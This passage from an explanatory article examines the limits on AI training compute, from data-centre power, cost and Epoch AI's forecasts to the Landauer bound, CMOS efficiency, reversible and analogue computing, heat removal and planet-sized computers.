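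Utilities increasingly want money in advance too. For contracts signed from January 2027, Virginia will require data centres to commit for 14 years and provide collateral of up to 1.5 million dollars per megawatt, or up to 1.5 billion dollars for a one-gigawatt site.

Chips and memory are also scarce, but TechRadar reports that new factories should ease both shortages by late 2027 or early 2028, before a lack of power could halt new construction around 2030.

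Capital would become the main obstacle for larger machines. Epoch AI puts the cost of the completed Colossus 2 at 58 billion dollars, or about 38 billion per gigawatt. At that price, the 25-gigawatt machine in the table would cost nearly a trillion dollars, and one at the latency wall would cost nearly a hundred trillion.

### How the 2024 forecast has held up

In 2024 Epoch AI forecast that a training run of $2 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP would be feasible by 2030, with power the first limit and the supply of chips the second. The run would be 5,000 times larger than that of Llama 3.1 405B, but Epoch AI expected it to need only about 200 times the power. Chips would be four times as efficient, 8-bit numbers would double the efficiency again, and the run would last three times as long:

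$$\frac{5{,}000}{4 \times 2 \times 3} \approx 200$$

This gives about 6 gigawatts. The forecast covered what would be technically possible and left open whether anyone would spend hundreds of billions of dollars on it.

So far construction has kept up with Epoch AI's forecast of 1 to 5 gigawatt sites by 2030. New Carlisle had passed 1 gigawatt by 2026, and the largest site planned, Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, should have 2.26 gigawatts in 2028. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year. If training runs also become 20 percent longer each year, as they have since 2010, the largest possible run grows 3.9-fold a year, close to the fourfold growth the forecast assumed.

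The national power supply looks better than it did in 2024, when Epoch AI's central estimate was that American data centres of all kinds would grow from 40 gigawatts to 90 by 2030. Rystad Energy now expects about 177 gigawatts by the end of 2029.

A developer starting from New Carlisle would need 25 times as much computation to reach $2 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP. A run of seven months instead of three would multiply computation by 2.3, and four more years of improvement in chips, at the past rate of 28 percent a year, would multiply it by 2.7. Power would then have to grow fourfold, to about 4 gigawatts, which two sites of Fairwater's planned size could supply together.

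However, the developer would have to give up almost everything else those sites could do. Epoch AI estimates that AI data centres divide their power roughly equally between training, experiments and running finished models. If only a third were available for one training run, the developer would need 12 gigawatts in total. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the world's total AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, so the largest runs can grow fourfold a year only by taking a larger share of that capacity or lasting longer.

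The machines may also cost more than forecasters thought. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reports Epoch AI's 2025 projection that the leading AI supercomputer of 2030 would draw 9 gigawatts and cost 200 billion dollars. At the price of Colossus 2, it would cost about 340 billion dollars. The forecast of $2 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP still looks achievable, but only for a developer with a lot of money and few competing uses for its chips.

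### The energy cost of forgetting

More efficient chips would get more computation out of the same power. The best-known limit on efficiency is the Landauer bound, named after the physicist Rolf Landauer, which is the least heat that a computer gives off when it erases one bit:

$$E = k_B T \ln 2$$

Here $T$ is the temperature above absolute zero and $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant, $1.38 \times 10^{-23}$ joules per kelvin. At room temperature the bound is $2.9 \times 10^{-21}$ joules. (Ho and colleagues give $4 \times 10^{-21}$, which leaves out the factor $\ln 2$.)

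Lloyd explains in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* that erasing information produces heat because the laws of physics never merge two different states into one. When a computer resets a bit to zero, the information about its earlier value has to move elsewhere. If it goes into the random motion of molecules, it becomes heat. An operation that turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0 loses no information, because the input can be worked out from the output. But an AND gate outputs 0 for three of its four possible inputs, so it loses information and has to give off heat.

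An H100 uses about $7 \times 10^{-13}$ joules for each 16-bit operation, 250 million times the bound for a single bit. Part of the gap comes from the number of transistors involved. The H100 has about 148,000 transistors for each operation it completes in a clock cycle, although only about a tenth of a chip's transistors typically switch in any one cycle.

The energy barrier between a 0 and a 1 also has to be well above the bound, or heat would keep flipping bits at random. Ho and colleagues estimate that reliable storage takes 10 to 100 times as much energy as the bound. Today's chips turn nearly all of this energy into heat each time they switch.

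Wires use even more energy. Sending a signal along a wire requires charging it, which takes energy proportional to its length. Transistors have shrunk and now need less energy, but the charge that a given length of wire holds has hardly changed since 2007. Moving data from separate memory chips takes still more energy, about 5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per bit, compared with 0.15 for the arithmetic in a 16-bit operation.

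### How much better ordinary chips can get

Ho and colleagues estimated the limit for CMOS, the technology behind nearly all present processors, by adding the energy that transistors and wires use in one 4-bit operation:

$$E = QN + cLNV^2$$

| Symbol | Meaning | Best possible value, by their estimate |
|---|---|---|
| $Q$ | energy lost each time a transistor switches | $3 \times 10^{-20}$ to $10^{-18}$ J |
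| $N$ | transistors switched, and wires charged, per operation | 30 to 3,000 |
| $c$ | capacitance of a metre of wire | $2 \times 10^{-11}$ to $2 \times 10^{-10}$ F |
| $L$ | average length of a wire | 12.5 to 190 nm |
| $V$ | voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 V |

If each value is at the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale, transistors and wires each use about $5 \times 10^{-17}$ joules. Transistors that used no energy would then only halve the total, because the wires would use as much as before.

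Ho and colleagues drew many random combinations from these ranges and got a central estimate of $4.7 \times 10^{15}$ 4-bit operations per joule. They assume that a 16-bit operation takes 16 times as much energy, which gives $2.9 \times 10^{14}$ 16-bit operations per joule, or 207 times the efficiency of the H100. The uncertainty is about a factor of five in either direction, so the possible improvement over the H100 could easily be 40-fold or 1,000-fold.

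The conversion from 4 to 16 bits adds to this uncertainty. If energy grew with the square of the number of bits, as Ho and colleagues assume, an H100 should be four times as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, but it is only twice as fast. If energy were proportional to the number of bits, the room left would be more than 800-fold.

GPU efficiency has doubled about every 2.7 years. At that rate, a 207-fold improvement over the H100, which Nvidia introduced in 2022, would take until the early 2040s. A training run at the latency wall would then need about 12 gigawatts instead of 2,500, if memory and network equipment improved as much as the processors. That is roughly twelve times the power of the largest site in 2026, so electricity might no longer be the tighter limit.

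### Storing numbers where they are used

The estimate by Ho and colleagues doesn't apply to machines that work differently from current chips. One alternative is modeled on the brain, where a synapse both stores a connection's strength and applies it to passing signals. A conventional chip stores its parameters in one place and does arithmetic in another. Fetching a 16-bit parameter from main memory takes about 80 picojoules, more than 500 times the energy of the arithmetic that uses it.

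Analogue chips can avoid this transfer by storing each parameter as the conductance of a component. The input arrives as a voltage, and the current through the component equals the voltage times the conductance. Currents that flow into the same wire add up, so a grid of these components can compute all of a layer's weighted sums at once.

Storing parameters in place saves less energy the more often a conventional chip would reuse each parameter. If a GPU fetches a parameter once and uses it for 1,000 tokens, the energy for fetching it falls to 0.08 picojoules per operation, about half the energy used for the arithmetic. Training uses large batches, so it saves much less than answering one user at a time. Training also has to adjust every parameter after each batch, which is harder if the parameters are physical properties of a component.

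Precision is also a difficulty for analogue chips. Sandberg cites an argument that keeping a physical quantity within one of $2^k$ ranges is about $2^k$ times as hard as keeping it within one of two, not $k$ times. An analogue signal with 8-bit precision has to stay within one of 256 ranges, whereas a digital chip can use eight signals with two ranges each. Neural networks tolerate low precision better than most programs, so this doesn't rule out analogue chips.

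A fair test would measure the energy a complete machine uses to train a model to a given loss, including what it uses to convert signals between analogue and digital form. Developers still train their largest models on conventional digital chips, so no such result exists for models of that size. The brain shows that a very different design can work on 20 watts, but it doesn't show that engineers can build one that learns as models trained on GPUs do.

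### Computing without erasing

Reversible computers avoid the Landauer bound by never erasing anything. Instead of an AND gate, they can use a gate with three inputs and three outputs that passes on the first two inputs unchanged and flips the third only if both are 1. If the third input is 0, the third output is the AND of the first two, and because the gate keeps those inputs, it can also run backwards. Lloyd credits Bennett with showing in 1973 that such operations are enough for any computation.

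Each operation takes its energy from a store, such as a battery, and returns it afterwards. Lloyd reports that engineers have built electronic circuits that work this way and dissipate considerably less energy than conventional ones. But processors need many circuits to work together, and Ho and colleagues warn that designers would have to change CMOS chips substantially to make signals arrive at the same time.

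The largest drawback of reversible computing is its low speed, because a circuit recovers more of its energy when it switches slowly. *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, a blog post on very large computers, estimates that slowing a reversible machine to about 3 percent of its full speed would reduce its power to a thousandth. The original power could then run a thousand times as many components and do about 32 times as much computing.

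This would not be worthwhile at present prices, because the buyer would need 32 times as much hardware for the same amount of computing, and electricity costs only about a tenth as much as an H100. Slow components would also be a serious problem for tasks that need many sequential steps. If every operation in a training run took 32 times as long, the latency wall would fall a thousandfold, from $2 \times 10^{31}$ FLOP to $2 \times 10^{28}$. Reversible hardware therefore suits very wide machines that don't have to be fast.

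### Getting the heat out

A dense machine can also overheat when it has plenty of power. The heat it produces grows with its volume, but it can lose heat only through its surface. For a solid sphere of radius $r$ that produces $P$ watts per cubic metre and cools by radiation alone, the two are equal when

$$\tfrac43\pi r^3 P = 4\pi r^2 \sigma T^4, \quad\text{so}\quad r = \frac{3\sigma T^4}{P}$$

where $\sigma$ is a physical constant, $5.67 \times 10^{-8}$. A larger sphere would become hotter than $T$. The blog post works this out for 3,600 kelvin, at which any molecular material melts. Present chips have to stay below about 100 °C, which makes the limits far smaller:

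| Heat produced | Largest radius at 100 °C | Largest radius at 3,600 K |
|---|---|---|
| 100 watts per cubic centimetre, similar to a chip | 0.03 mm | 29 cm |
| 0.014 watts per cubic centimetre, similar to a brain | 23 cm | 2 km |

Real computers pump the heat away with air or liquid, which allows a much larger machine, but the pipes take up space. In the post's model, the volume left for computing eventually grows only with the square of the radius, so each doubling of the radius halves the share of the machine that computes. The pipes, like the blood vessels of a growing brain, also push components apart, so signals take longer to travel between them.

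A data centre has plenty of room for cooling pipes, so heat doesn't limit its total size. Heat matters most for GPUs that share a layer of the network, because they have to be close together and stay cool.

### A computer larger than the Earth

Sandberg designed a planet-sized computer, which he calls Zeus, around these constraints. Zeus is a ball of diamond-like material 18,000 kilometres across, with 1.8 times the mass of the Earth. Each node is 0.3 millimetres wide, which is how far light travels in the trillionth of a second the node takes for one step. Each node has about a hundred links, and one in a hundred links goes to a distant part of the machine.

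Those few long links take up 2,200 times as much space as all the nodes. If the nodes formed a layer on the surface, like the cortex of a brain, the layer would be only 1,350 metres thick, and wiring would fill the rest of the planet. Similarly, white matter takes up a larger share of the volume in larger primate brains.

Sandberg keeps Zeus at 4 kelvin to lower the Landauer bound, but a cold object radiates very little heat. Zeus can lose only about 10 gigawatts this way, around ten times the capacity of New Carlisle, which is enough to erase $2.6 \times 10^{32}$ bits a second. It would have about $5 \times 10^{28}$ nodes (Sandberg gives $5 \times 10^{37}$, which would not fit into the layer he describes). Each node could erase about 5,000 bits a second while performing a trillion steps, so nearly all of its steps would have to be reversible.

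Zeus also runs through tens of billions of steps in the time a signal takes to cross it. Like the machine the size of a dwarf planet, it could work as a single unit only if it ran far more slowly, at a few dozen steps a second. Spreading the machine out would make heat easier to remove. Sandberg's second design, a swarm of computers around a star like the Sun, could use $3 \times 10^{25}$ watts, but a message between two of its parts would take 11 minutes on average.

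### The most a kilogram can compute

Quantum mechanics sets a limit that depends only on energy. A system with average energy $E$ needs at least a time of $\pi\hbar/2E$ to change into a state that one can reliably tell apart from the first, where $\hbar$ is Planck's constant divided by $2\pi$. Lloyd applies this to a kilogram of matter, using $E = mc^2$ for its energy, and finds that it can perform at most

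$$\frac{2mc^2}{\pi\hbar} \approx 5.4\times10^{50}\ \text{operations per second}$$

The limit is the same for a few fast components as for many slow ones. Hans Bremermann proposed a similar figure in the early 1960s, about $2 \times 10^{50}$ bits per second for a kilogram, but Lloyd notes that critics found errors in Bremermann's use of the uncertainty principle. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* argues that gravity makes the limit a thousand times lower for parallel computation and a billion times lower for serial computation.

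No machine could come close in practice. To use all its energy, Lloyd's one-kilogram computer would have to turn its matter into radiation at more than 500 million degrees, and removing its errors would take about as much power as the Sun gives off. For ordinary matter, with one bit on each atomic nucleus, Lloyd puts the limit at about $10^{40}$ operations per second, compared with about $10^{21}$ for New Carlisle. If each of the $10^{40}$ operations erased one bit at room temperature, the kilogram would give off $3 \times 10^{19}$ watts, 60 million times the average combined output of American power stations.

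Heat would stop any foreseeable machine long before it reached Lloyd's or Bremermann's limit. Even the Landauer bound will matter little as long as chips use most of their energy driving wires and making bits reliable. Grid connections, chip prices and CMOS efficiency will determine how large machines can become over the next two decades.

The outermost limit does constrain exhaustive search. If Lloyd's computer could test one combination per operation, it would need a year to try every combination of values for about 193 yes-or-no variables. A computer with the mass of the Earth could cover about 275 variables in the same time.
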